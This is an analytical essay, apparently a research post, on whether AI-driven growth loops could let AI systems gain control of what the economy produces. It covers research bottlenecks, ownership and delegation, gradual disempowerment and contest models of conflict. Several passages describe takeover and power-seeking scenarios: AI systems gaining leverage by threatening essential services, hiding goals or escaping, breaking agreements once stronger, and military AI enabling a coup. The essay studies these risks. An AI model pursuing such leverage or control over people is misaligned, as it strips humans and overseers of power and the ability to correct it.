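The values for hardware and general research come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020), and the value for software comes from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024). Each value is the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of the technology. A β of 0.2 means that chips improved five times as fast, in percentage terms, as research effort grew. In the economy as a whole, research effort grew about three times as fast as productivity.

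The low thresholds therefore depend mostly on the history of computer chips. Automating a task in hardware research has five times the effect of automating one in ordinary production. (The column gives about ten times, which doesn't fit these values.) Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) starts from a similar figure: technology doubled about five times for each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research. But those inputs included equipment and materials, and if thinking made up only 60% of them, doubling the thinking alone would give about three doublings, or a β of 0.33. Forethought then doubles its estimate to about six, because better chips also allow more capable AI, and lowers it to about four, because the easiest improvements get used up first. It makes an unspecified further cut because chipmakers may be approaching physical limits,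 but still expects the number to be comfortably above one.

The table shows the fraction of tasks that AI would have to take over at three values of β_H, the last of which assumes that chips are as hard to improve as software:

| Where AI takes over tasks | β_H = 0.2 | β_H = 0.33 | β_H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 13% | 18% | 29% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% | 25% | 50% |
| Hardware research only | 20% | 33% | 100% |
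| Software research only | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even in the right-hand column, software and hardware research together need far less automation than either would alone. Similarly, Forethought guesses that software alone has about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration, software and chip design together about 75%, and both plus automated chip production about 90%. It calls these figures very rough, and they don't account for laws and other human decisions that might slow the process.

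The loops also run at different speeds, since a better chip design has no effect until a factory has made the chips. An economy could pass the threshold because of its hardware research and still wait years for the first round of better chips.

### When a company's revenue joins the loop

A single company can gain from linked loops long before the whole economy does. Cunningham and colleagues add a term to their own calculation for revenue that a company spends on training compute. In their figures, 1% more training compute raises capability by as much as 1% better software does, about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, revenue must supply the other 0.44. It would do so if each index point let the company spend about 7% more on training:

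0.44/6.5 ≈ 0.07

Anthropic's annualised revenue grew more than 27-fold between the start of 2025 and March 2026. If its models gained 16 index points in that time, revenue grew by about 20% per point, well above the 7% needed. But much of the growth probably came from customers who were just starting to use AI, and a company can gain each new customer only once. The calculation also assumes the company can buy more chips without driving up their price. This is more reasonable for one company than for the whole industry, so one developer's loop may be strong partly because that developer takes chips and customers from others.

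### Output limited by the slowest input

Suppose a workshop makes left shoes by machine and 100 right shoes a day by hand. It sells 100 pairs a day. If it buys a machine that can make a million left shoes a day, it still sells 100 pairs.

The combined condition rules this out by assumption. It treats tasks as having an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1, which means that more of one task can always partly make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume instead that σ is about 0.3. Tasks are then "weak links", and an unlimited amount of some tasks can't make up for a shortage of the rest. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a fraction s of the economy, and nothing else changed, total output would be multiplied by

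(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Part of the economy with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, about the share of software | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| A third, perhaps all mental work | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Unlimited free software would therefore make the economy only about 1 or 2% larger if σ is 0.5 or less. This understates the gain somewhat, because the people who used to write software could take other jobs. The bottom row also shows how much the gain depends on σ, which is hard to measure for an economy that doesn't exist yet.

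Historical evidence gives some support to the weak-links idea. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, yet capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%, and growth did not take off. As machines got better and cheaper, they made up a smaller part of the cost of each task they did, which nearly cancelled the effect of machines taking over new tasks. However, Jones and Tonetti got the task figures by asking ChatGPT to research lists of tasks, a step they call heroic.

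A similar effect could weaken the combined condition. With bottlenecks, the f in each term becomes AI's share of the cost of all tasks, rather than the fraction of tasks that AI does. Suppose this share is 20% in every sector, above the 13% threshold. If AI labour then becomes four times as plentiful relative to human labour and σ is 0.5, AI's share falls to about 6% and growth stops accelerating, even though the AI works as well as before. Davidson and colleagues call this endogenous dampening.

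They reply that AI will also take over new tasks, which raises its share of costs again. They show that growth can still be explosive if this happens fast enough. In the example, AI would have to spread to new tasks quickly enough to keep its share above 13% as AI labour became more plentiful. Explosive growth therefore depends on how fast AI learns new tasks, which a single estimate of how many it can do now doesn't measure.

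Jones and Tonetti's simulations also allow for new automation, including automation of research. In one, machines everywhere keep improving relative to people at the rate seen in private business since 1950, and growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In the other, all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need a person. If 3% of tasks do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

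Both groups of economists expect feedback to speed up growth, and expect growth to become explosive if machines eventually do everything. They disagree about how long the last tasks that require humans will hold growth back.

### Researchers without enough chips

In AI research, the bottleneck might be computing power for experiments. A million AI researchers could propose a million changes to a training method, but existing chips couldn't run a million large tests at once.

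Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, test whether researchers and computing power can replace each other. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, so they look at how much companies responded by using more of it per employee. They use 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek, from 2014 to 2024.

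In the simpler model, σ is 2.6, so researchers and computing power are good substitutes. Researchers who are short of computing power can choose their experiments more carefully or run smaller ones. An explosion in software alone then depends on the usual condition that extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Their other model counts experiments instead of raw computing power. If researchers have to test ideas on AI models nearly as large as the best existing ones, each experiment needs more computing power as those models grow. Under that assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.1. σ can't meaningfully be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, researchers and experiments would be perfect complements, like left and right shoes, so more AI researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.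 An explosion on a fixed supply of chips would then require ideas to get easier to find over time, in which case human researchers could have caused one on their own.

The data don't show which model is right. If the simpler one were correct, taking the size of the best AI models into account should have made no difference, but it changed the answer completely. But Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. As a result, the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data, so it is hard to tell how much that number matters. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive.

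Companies could learn more about how researchers and computing power work together without revealing any secrets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If managers said that doubling either one alone would hardly help but doubling both would make progress twice as fast, the two inputs would be strong complements.

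Even if experiments are a bottleneck now, AI could ease it by learning more from each one. Researchers who can predict how a large model will behave from a test a thousandth of its size can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one at full size. The bottleneck would remain if this skill stayed fixed, but if AI kept getting better at it, the same chips would support a growing number of useful experiments. Linked loops can also ease the bottleneck by supplying more chips. Progress in software would then depend on how quickly the industry could design, pay for and build them.

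### Algorithms that need ever larger computers

A shortage of chips could matter even if experiments were free, because some of the best algorithms save little on small computers. By one estimate, better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to train a language model 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the algorithms responsible. They replaced the newer components of a small modern language model with older ones and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same performance.

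Most components saved less than half the computing power. The separate savings multiply to about 22-fold, but the measured total was only about 8-fold because the improvements overlapped.

Much of the rest came from the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. The advantage of transformers grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain when they extrapolate to the computers of 2023. The switch to transformers supplied a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data supplied 3.7. Both changes depend on scale, while everything else together added a factor of only about 2.6.

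If that is right, part of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from growth in computing power, which made an existing invention more valuable every year. Adding thousands of AI researchers without adding chips would then achieve less than past trends suggest. Developers with the most computing power would also have an advantage, since the same published algorithm saves a large developer more than a small one.

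Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme formula, in which A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T)·T

With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A above 100 doesn't increase capability until T grows too.

They also reply that developers may have found algorithms that work best on large computers because those developers expected larger computers every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that save computing power at the present scale. Nobody knows how many such methods exist. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, so the figures for large models rely on a very long extrapolation.

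Data could also be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most progress in algorithms has really been progress in data. Filtering out bad text probably helps only once. But developers also train models on practice tasks with answers that a computer can check, and AI could help create more of these.

### How many researchers can work at once

Even with unlimited chips and data, only a limited number of researchers could usefully work at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with production. Adding an identical factory doubles the output of goods, but a second team that writes the same paper adds no knowledge.

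The usual research equation allows for some duplicated effort, but it puts no upper limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. If the exponent λ is 0.7, a million times as many researchers make progress about 16,000 times as fast, so they finish a year of the original group's work in 33 minutes. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them before they know what to try next.

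In AI research, too, many steps in a training run have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once but don't make any single run faster. AI researchers also have to combine what they learn and avoid repeating each other's work. Trammell therefore adds another variable to the model, the technology for dividing up research, which includes better simulators and software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology, limits progress.

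If the technology for dividing up research improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than the field as a whole, growth takes longer to become explosive. If it only keeps pace with the field, automating research may bring faster exponential growth but not explosive growth.

Copies of an AI system start with the same knowledge and can share code and experimental records directly, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together. AI systems could also become better researchers, which would help even if their number stayed the same. At present, though, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

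Nobody has properly measured the point at which adding AI agents to a research problem stops helping. Trammell proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem and the same amount of time. Past growth in the number of human researchers is a weak guide, because it never came close to a millionfold increase.

### Scarce human tasks as leverage

Bottlenecks also affect how income is divided between workers and the owners of capital. When left shoes become almost free, nearly the whole price of a pair goes to whoever makes the right shoe. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the same happens across the entire economy. If 3% of tasks always need a person, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero and workers receive nearly everything, even though machines do 97% of the tasks. If machines can eventually do the last 3% as well, capital's share rises to 100%.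 In an intermediate case, where the human tasks dwindle but never disappear, capital's share stays at about 36%.

A task that only people can do gives them leverage as well as pay, because they can refuse to do it. If automated chip factories still needed human technicians to repair their machines, the technicians could cut off the supply of new chips by going on strike. AI systems might do far more of the work and still have less leverage if their owners could easily replace one system with another.

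However, this leverage belongs to the people who can do the task, not to humanity as a whole. A few thousand technicians might become very rich and powerful while everyone else depended on them or on the state. If millions of people could do the job, a single worker who refused would be replaced, so workers would need a union or a law to use their leverage. Even highly paid technicians have a say in what the factory makes only if they can attach conditions to their work.

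AI systems can gain leverage in the same way. If people forgot how to run an electricity grid and only one AI system could do it, that system would be the scarce link. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also warns that damage to one weak link can be very costly, for example if someone uses AI to hack the financial system. An AI system, or a person using one, could gain leverage by threatening an essential service even without being able to run it.

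Scarcity also gives firms a reason to automate the scarce task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm automates a task as soon as a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. A hospital won't replace a nurse who earns $40 an hour with a robot that costs $200 an hour. But if nursing is one of the last human jobs and wages rise to $250, hospitals will use the robot even if it hasn't improved. The only exceptions are tasks that machines can't do at any price and tasks that the law reserves for people.

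People might get little warning before they lose their leverage. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, average incomes follow almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or humans keep doing 3% of them forever. Workers could earn more each year in both cases, and they would have the most bargaining power while it was still unclear whether they would keep it.

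## Who controls what AI systems produce

Testing the fifth premise, that AI systems gain control of what their growth produces, requires looking at who makes the decisions as well as who owns the property. The only technician who can repair a chip factory has some power over it, even if it belongs entirely to shareholders who may not know how it works. AI could separate ownership from control much further, since a system that owns nothing can still choose what a company buys, makes and sells.

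### Ownership, delegation and dependence

Suppose a pension fund lets an AI system manage its investments. The members own the money because the law will enforce their claim to it. The trustees have delegated control, so the system decides what to buy, but they can overrule or replace it. They become dependent on the system if they couldn't run the fund without it, or if they can no longer tell its good decisions from its bad ones and so have no good way to know when to use their right to overrule it.

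Checking the system's trades soon becomes expensive. If it makes 1,000 a day and each takes a person ten minutes to check, checking them all requires about 21 full-time staff. One person could check 50 at random instead. If five trades a day are harmful, that person will see a harmful one about every four days, and may not recognise it. The trustees could have a second AI system check the first, but they would then depend on the second.

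A party can also have power that it never uses. Bales describes a view on which one party dominates another if it could control the other without having to consider the other's interests. On this view, an AI system that could bankrupt the fund by stopping work has power over the trustees, even if it has served them well for years.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz expects competition to push organisations from delegating to AI into depending on it. A fund whose staff approve every trade will be slower than its rivals and may lose customers. The staff will know that they understand less than the system does, that they are slowing it down, and that the fund may replace them if they argue. This can happen without the system disobeying anyone, but only if speed is worth more than the mistakes it causes. Trustees who reviewed only the few decisions large enough to ruin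 the fund would lose little time and keep much of their control.

Revenue figures can't show how far control has shifted to AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring this more directly, for example by tracking what fraction of major company decisions AI systems make and how much money these systems spend without human supervision.

### What the law allows

American law generally treats an AI agent as a tool of whoever uses it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract that no person has read, and the contract binds the people or companies they act for. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024. An Air Canada chatbot had given a customer wrong information about fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and made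 the airline compensate the customer.

AI agents that shop for people spend their users' money. Under a payment standard that Google announced in September 2025, a customer can sign a digital instruction in advance, for example to buy concert tickets below a certain price as soon as they go on sale. The agent can then buy the tickets without asking again, but the customer owns them and owes the bill.

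Several American lawmakers and judges have refused to let AI systems own property. Utah passed a law in 2024 that bars its public bodies from recognising an AI system as a legal person. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that an AI system can't be the author of a copyrighted work, partly because copyright is property and a machine can't own property. A bill introduced in Ohio the same year would bar AI systems from owning property and managing companies.

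Such rules keep ownership with people but don't prevent dependence, since a human director could comply by signing whatever an AI system recommended. There are also ways around them. Mowshowitz expects many people to agree to act as an AI system's "sock puppet". An AI system that has the key to a cryptocurrency account can spend what is in it. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law already allows a company with no human members to follow a program's instructions, though other lawyers dispute this.

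Others want to give AI systems more rights. Barnett (2024) argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that an AI system with goals of its own but no rights has a reason to hide those goals or try to escape. Legal freedoms would let it pursue its goals openly and give it something to lose by breaking the law. Such freedoms, like the A-corps that *How to Count AIs* proposes, might remove a reason for conflict, but they would also give AI systems a first share of capital.

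### How economic weight could become political power

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems could gain power even without owning much. In their view, institutions serve people largely because they need them. American firms need people as customers, whose spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and as workers, who receive about 60% of income. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI removed these needs, several feedback loops could start, and each depends on a step that might fail:

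| Loop | How it would run | Step it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Firms replace workers, people have less to spend, and firms turn to customers run by AI | The gains don't return to people through shares or taxes |
| Lobbying | AI profits pay for lobbying, which removes rules that slow replacement, which raises profits | Money outweighs votes |
| Government | AI firms pay most of the taxes and AI does most police work, so citizens lose influence and can't stop further replacement | Governments listen to citizens mainly because they need them |
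| Culture | AI supplies more of people's news, entertainment and company, and people grow more willing to hand over decisions | People don't turn away from AI that harms them |

The loops can strengthen one another. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both governments and public attitudes.

A remedy for one loop can also make another worse. A government could interrupt the business loop by taxing AI firms and paying every citizen an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state no longer depended on them for revenue. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests giving people money once, requiring them to invest it, and letting them spend only the returns. The government wouldn't have to renew this income every year, but it would still have to protect people's property. That protection would matter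 more than it does now, because people living entirely on investments couldn't replace lost savings by working, as workers can today.

The best historical evidence for the government loop comes from rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar sources. Their governments need little tax revenue and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so they can more easily ignore everyone else. But Norway grew rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because it was a stable democracy before it found oil. Politicians also court pensioners because they vote, even though pensioners tend to receive more from the state than they pay in.

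Mowshowitz also doubts that taxes are the crucial link, arguing that governments have to care about ordinary people mainly because those people could rebel or stop working, and that AI would remove both threats. No state has ever been able to do without its people's labour and obedience, so none of these cases tests the whole loop.

### Whether the power goes to owners or to AI

Davidson's main objection is that these loops would shift power from most people to a few others, not to AI. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to people who own capital, and they can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between easily copied workers might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything left. Davidson also doubts that competition would lead people to give AI systems their own capital, because an owner can let a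 system make as much money as possible without supervision and still keep the proceeds.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* explains why loyal AI would especially help a small group. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders of such large undertakings have to persuade their staff that the work is at least acceptable, but they would not have to persuade loyal AI workers. If a country's military AI obeyed one official instead of the law, that official could carry out a coup without human soldiers.

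Kulveit replied that formal power doesn't always remain real power. British officials, for example, do many things in the King's name without him having much say. Kulveit expects AI systems in a government department to serve the department rather than the minister who nominally runs it, because people at the top of large institutions often serve the institution more than they control it. If all the systems answered to a president personally, the country would have changed from a republic into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both citizens and the state to fight that. Davidson asked why the ministers wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals.

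History offers some support to both sides. One reader of Davidson's post pointed out that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II deposed before later monarchs gave way peacefully. The English aristocracy declined more gradually. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Wilbin in an interview that aristocrats owned all the land and had all the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth from industry. But that wealth went to industrialists, who could legally keep it. AI systems would be in a similar position only if they could keep what they earned or decide how people spent it.

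Much therefore depends on whether AI systems do what their owners want when the owners can't check. Davidson describes a scenario in which AI systems serve people badly without seeking power. Everyone has to use them to compete, but each system gives its owner only a little value and puts over 99% of the resources to other uses. Davidson doubts that this would last, because millions of AI researchers could work on correcting the fault. But those AI researchers might have the same fault. Davidson guesses that if AI did serve its owners well, all humans losing power would be about ten times less likely than either a few people taking nearly all of it or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals.

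Davidson's objection is convincing for AI systems that reliably follow their owners' wishes. Premise 5 therefore holds only if some systems don't, or if people deliberately give AI systems property and authority.

### A smaller share of a larger economy

People might not be worse off even if AI systems gained power. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025) describes "peaceful human disempowerment", in which humans lose much of their share of wealth, prestige and decision-making but live alongside AI systems without violence. If the human share of income fell from 100% to 1% while total income grew 1,000-fold, human income would be ten times as high.

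In a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Barnett compares this to the decline of the aristocracy. Aristocrats lost influence as a class during the Industrial Revolution, but many of them lived no worse, and most other people gained. Barnett adds that AI systems may matter morally themselves, in which case human welfare shouldn't be the only consideration. Someone could accept that moral claim and still doubt that the change would be peaceful.

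The arithmetic also holds only for things that an economy can make more of. If people and AI systems bought land in proportion to their wealth, people with 1% of the wealth would get 1% of the world's land, an area slightly smaller than Mongolia. Someone whose income rose tenfold while their rent rose a hundredfold would be worse off in absolute as well as relative terms. Laws could reserve enough land and energy for people, but people would need enough power to enforce them.

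Readers asked Barnett what people could offer AI systems in trade if machines did almost everything better. Barnett replied that people could trade their property, much as pensioners live on savings instead of wages. Any one person is also far weaker than the rest of society, yet most people live safely because society upholds the law.

In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that a united society could take almost anything from a lone individual, but this rarely happens because the others don't unite. He thinks AI systems in America and China are similarly unlikely to unite against humans. He also expects cheap copies of leading models to keep ownership widely spread, so he thinks checks and balances will last.

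Mowshowitz argues that gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI systems to unite. He compares humans' position to that of monkeys, which survive where people choose to leave them room, not because of checks and balances among humans.

The law protects a lone person partly because everyone else may need the same protection one day, and AI systems might not think they shared that need with people. The comparison with monkeys overlooks that humans, unlike monkeys, would start out with nearly all the property and could write the first rules. If AI systems used the same courts and property rights to settle disputes among themselves, taking human property might make their own less secure. But if they could easily make an exception for humans, as slave-owning societies made exceptions to their own laws, the protection Barnett describes would be weak.

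The danger might also change as AI improves. Bales argues that AI systems have the most reason to control people when the systems are strong enough to do so but still need human labour or fear human resistance. Far more capable systems might have no use for that control, though they could still take resources that people need.

### Resistance as negative feedback

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios in which people gradually lose influence to AI contain only positive feedback, with each loss leading to the next while people do almost nothing about it. In practice, workers strike, voters change governments, and people who feel their freedom is threatened often try harder to assert it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly to limit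 the use of AI. Many of the people AI displaces will be skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause a political upheaval before such AI exists, and calls this a "social singularity". People who believed AI was about to take over might stop it from being built, which would make the prediction false. Reactions would also differ between countries. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and China's Communist Party tightly controls the economy, so Jedlička doubts humans would lose influence everywhere at once.

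The historical examples are less encouraging than they may seem. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and that suppressing a revolt may strengthen a government. People who earn their living from AI companies might form a large bloc that defends them. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that companies and countries that hold back will lose to those that don't.

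Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong any of these reactions would be, though their strength decides the outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that the economic loops have a combined strength of 0.8, which multiplies the effect of outside growth by five. If politics adds 0.3, the total passes 1 and growth accelerates. If resistance subtracts 0.3, the total is 0.5 and the multiplier falls to two.

### From resources to winning a dispute

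Economists often describe a dispute with a contest function. If one side puts in resources x and the other y, the first side's chance of winning, or its share of whatever they are fighting over, is

x^m/(x^m + y^m)

The exponent m measures how decisive resources are. With 60 units against 40, the stronger side gets:

| m | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger side's share | 50% | 55% | 60% | 69% | 88% |

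At m = 5, for example, a resource ratio of 1.5 gives odds of winning of 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6 to 1. A 1% rise in the resource ratio raises the odds by about m%, so m is another elasticity. This is the same formula as for balls falling into bins, so if both sides commit the same fraction of their resources, the larger side gains share when m is above 1 and loses it when m is below 1.

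The value of m varies between disputes. A slightly stronger army may destroy a weaker one on open ground, but walls and trenches help the weaker side hold out. Propaganda may have a low m if it soon becomes as engaging as it can be. One of Davidson's readers imagined pro-human groups paying for 1% of the AI systems producing content and pro-AI groups paying for the other 99%. If both could produce equally engaging material, m would be close to zero, and people would choose the message they preferred.

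The resources must also be ones that can affect the outcome of the dispute. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading other forces not to intervene. Those soldiers had a tiny share of the national income but a large share of the force available that day. AI systems in charge of an army's weapons could likewise have far more power than their share of the economy suggests. A law that kept weapons under human control would leave them with less power than that share suggests.

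### The paradox of power

So far both sides have put the same fraction of their resources into the contest, and on that assumption the weaker side seems bound to lose whenever m is high. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), the economist Jack Hirshleifer let each side choose how to divide its resources between the contest and production. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, which is then divided according to the contest. Hirshleifer found that the poorer side often catches up because it has more reason to fight, since most of what it can win is produced by the other side.

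Suppose that two sides have 60 and 40 units, that each unit spent on production yields one unit of output, and that m is 1. Each side then does best to spend 25 units on the contest, given that the other does the same. This is 42% of the richer side's resources and 63% of the poorer side's. They put the remaining 50 units into production and get 25 units of output each, so the poorer side catches up completely.

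The table gives the poorer side's share of output, first if both sides spend the same fraction on the contest and then if each makes its best choice:

| Resources | m | Same fraction | Best choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 1 | 40% | 50% |
| 60 and 40 | 2 | 31% | 50% |
| 60 and 40 | 5 | 12% | 45% |
| 90 and 10 | 1 | 10% | 32% |
| 90 and 10 | 2 | 1% | 17% |
| 90 and 10 | 5 | Below 0.01% | 5% |

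The poorer side can get half of the output only if it can match the other side's spending on the contest. To do that, it must hold a quarter of all resources at m = 1, a third at m = 2 and about 42% at m = 5. With less, it spends everything it has on the contest and still gets less than half. In the bottom row it ends up with less than its original 10%, so the paradox fails when one side is far richer and resources are also highly decisive.

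Hirshleifer's result can fail for other reasons in a dispute between people and AI systems. Hirshleifer treats each side as a single decision-maker, but each of ten million people might prefer to let the others do the fighting. Copies of one AI system might find it easier to act together. A richer side could also keep its output out of reach, for example in places only its own machines could enter, leaving the poorer side less to win.

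People would also need to be able to use their resources. Shares in a company give people little power over the AI systems that run it if those systems also handle every order to sell. If AI systems did most of the work of lawyers, soldiers and campaign staff, people's 40 units would help them only if the systems they hired sided with them. Someone who depends on AI may therefore have much less power than their wealth suggests.

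Fighting also wastes a lot. At 60 against 40 and m = 1, the two sides produce 50 units when they could have produced 100, so an agreement to share equally without fighting would double what each receives. This supports Barnett's case for giving AI systems something to gain from the law. Bales similarly argues that trade may be a safer way than force for AI systems to get what they want from people, especially if people can ally with other AI systems.

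But the two sides would have to trust such an agreement. If AI systems expected to be much stronger in ten years, they might accept a deal now and break it later, and people who foresaw this might prefer to fight early. Countries might also struggle to trust each other's promises. Davidson imagines that one country's AI would have to inspect the training data and code of another country's AI to confirm that it would keep a promise. The second country might refuse for fear that the inspector would pass on its secrets.

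### When politics adds to economic growth

A simple example puts the economic and political feedback together. Suppose that AI systems which answer to nobody control 60% of all resources, that people control the rest, and that the AI systems' resources grow 5 percentage points faster each year. After a year, growth alone raises their share to 61.2%. Now let a political contest decide who gets a tenth of all resources, through taxes, permits and public contracts, while everyone keeps the rest:

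| Political contest | AI systems' share after one year |
|---|---|
| None | 61.2% |
| m = 2, both sides commit the same fraction | 62.2% |
| m = 1, both sides commit the same fraction | 61.2% |
| m = 1, people commit twice the fraction | 59.5% |
| m = 2, people commit twice the fraction | 58.9% |

Politics adds to the effect of economic growth when both sides try equally hard and resources are highly decisive. It offsets that effect when people try hard enough to make up for having fewer resources. In the last two rows, people more than cancel a year of faster growth by AI systems. A higher m helps them there because they are putting more into the contest than their opponents.

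If people always commit twice the fraction of their resources to politics that AI systems do, politics works in people's favour at every division of resources when m is 1. When m is 2, it does so only until AI systems control 80% of resources, and when m is 5, only until they control about 70%. Past these thresholds, people have too few resources for the doubled effort to compensate, and politics speeds up the shift toward AI control.

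Laws and institutions affect how far wealth determines who controls what AI systems produce, and how much effort people can make to contest that control. Equal votes, limits on campaign spending and independent courts make wealth less decisive. People can make a greater effort if unions, parties or agreements between countries stop each of them from leaving the work to others, and if they can still withhold some scarce kind of labour. They lose these advantages if AI systems run the police and the courts, or if companies can avoid a restriction by moving abroad.

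A government with few limits on its power could help people now but endanger them later. While humans still control nearly everything, a simple majority could tax or take back whatever AI systems gained. If AI systems later controlled most of the resources that decide political disputes, the same lack of limits would help them take the rest. Constitutional protections that are hard for either side to remove could slow early action against AI, but they would protect people best if they were in place before AI systems gained that control.

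## Physical limits and what happens to shares when growth stops

The feedback loops that could lead to AI dominance all need chips, electricity, money and places to put machines. If any of these ran short early enough, the argument's sixth premise, that nothing stops the process before dominance, would be false. But a limit on total resources does not determine how they are divided, and it can make the parties fight harder over them.

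### Chips, electricity and money

AI's computing power is growing much faster than the world's supply of electricity:

| Quantity | Growth in a year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power at the largest single site | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Power capacity of the largest single site | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| Electricity use, AI-focused data centres (2025) | 50% | 21 months |
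| Electricity use, all data centres (2025) | 17% | 4.4 years |
| Electricity use, whole world (2026 forecast) | 3.6% | 20 years |

The chip figure comes from Epoch AI, which finds that growth has slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023. The figures for single sites come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The rest come from two International Energy Agency (IEA) publications, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* and *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*.

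Computing can grow faster than the electricity supply because newer chips do more computation per unit of electricity and data centres can take a larger share of the supply. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 1.7% of the 28,600 used worldwide. If their use grew by 50% a year, in ten years they would need about as much electricity as the whole world uses now. The IEA expects much slower growth, to about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. It projects that AI-focused data centres will triple their use by then, or about 25% a year, half their 2025 growth rate.

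Shortages are one reason for the lower forecast. Developers often wait a long time for a grid connection. Some build gas power stations on site, but to be reliable these need 30 to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses, and gas turbines are scarce. The IEA also expects a shortage of the fast memory in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported in July that up to half of the year's planned capacity could be late. Such shortages are more likely to delay growth than to end it, because they raise prices, which gives suppliers a reason to build more factories.

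A chip shortage also limits AI less than it might seem to. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, so each unit of computing power did about 1.8 times as much work.

Money may be a harder limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year, and the IEA expected the largest technology companies to raise their investment by 75% in 2026. If AI spending grew by 75% every year, within six years it would pass $25 trillion, which is roughly the world's total investment today. It could then grow only as fast as total investment did, so AI would have to make the whole economy grow faster to sustain its own growth.

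Individual developers can increase their compute faster than the industry for a while, as Epoch AI notes OpenAI and Anthropic have been doing. But a developer that started with 10% of all AI compute and quadrupled its compute every year, while the total grew 2.5-fold a year, would have 66% of the total after four years and need 105% after five. It would have to slow to the industry's pace before the end of the fifth year.

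### Local opposition

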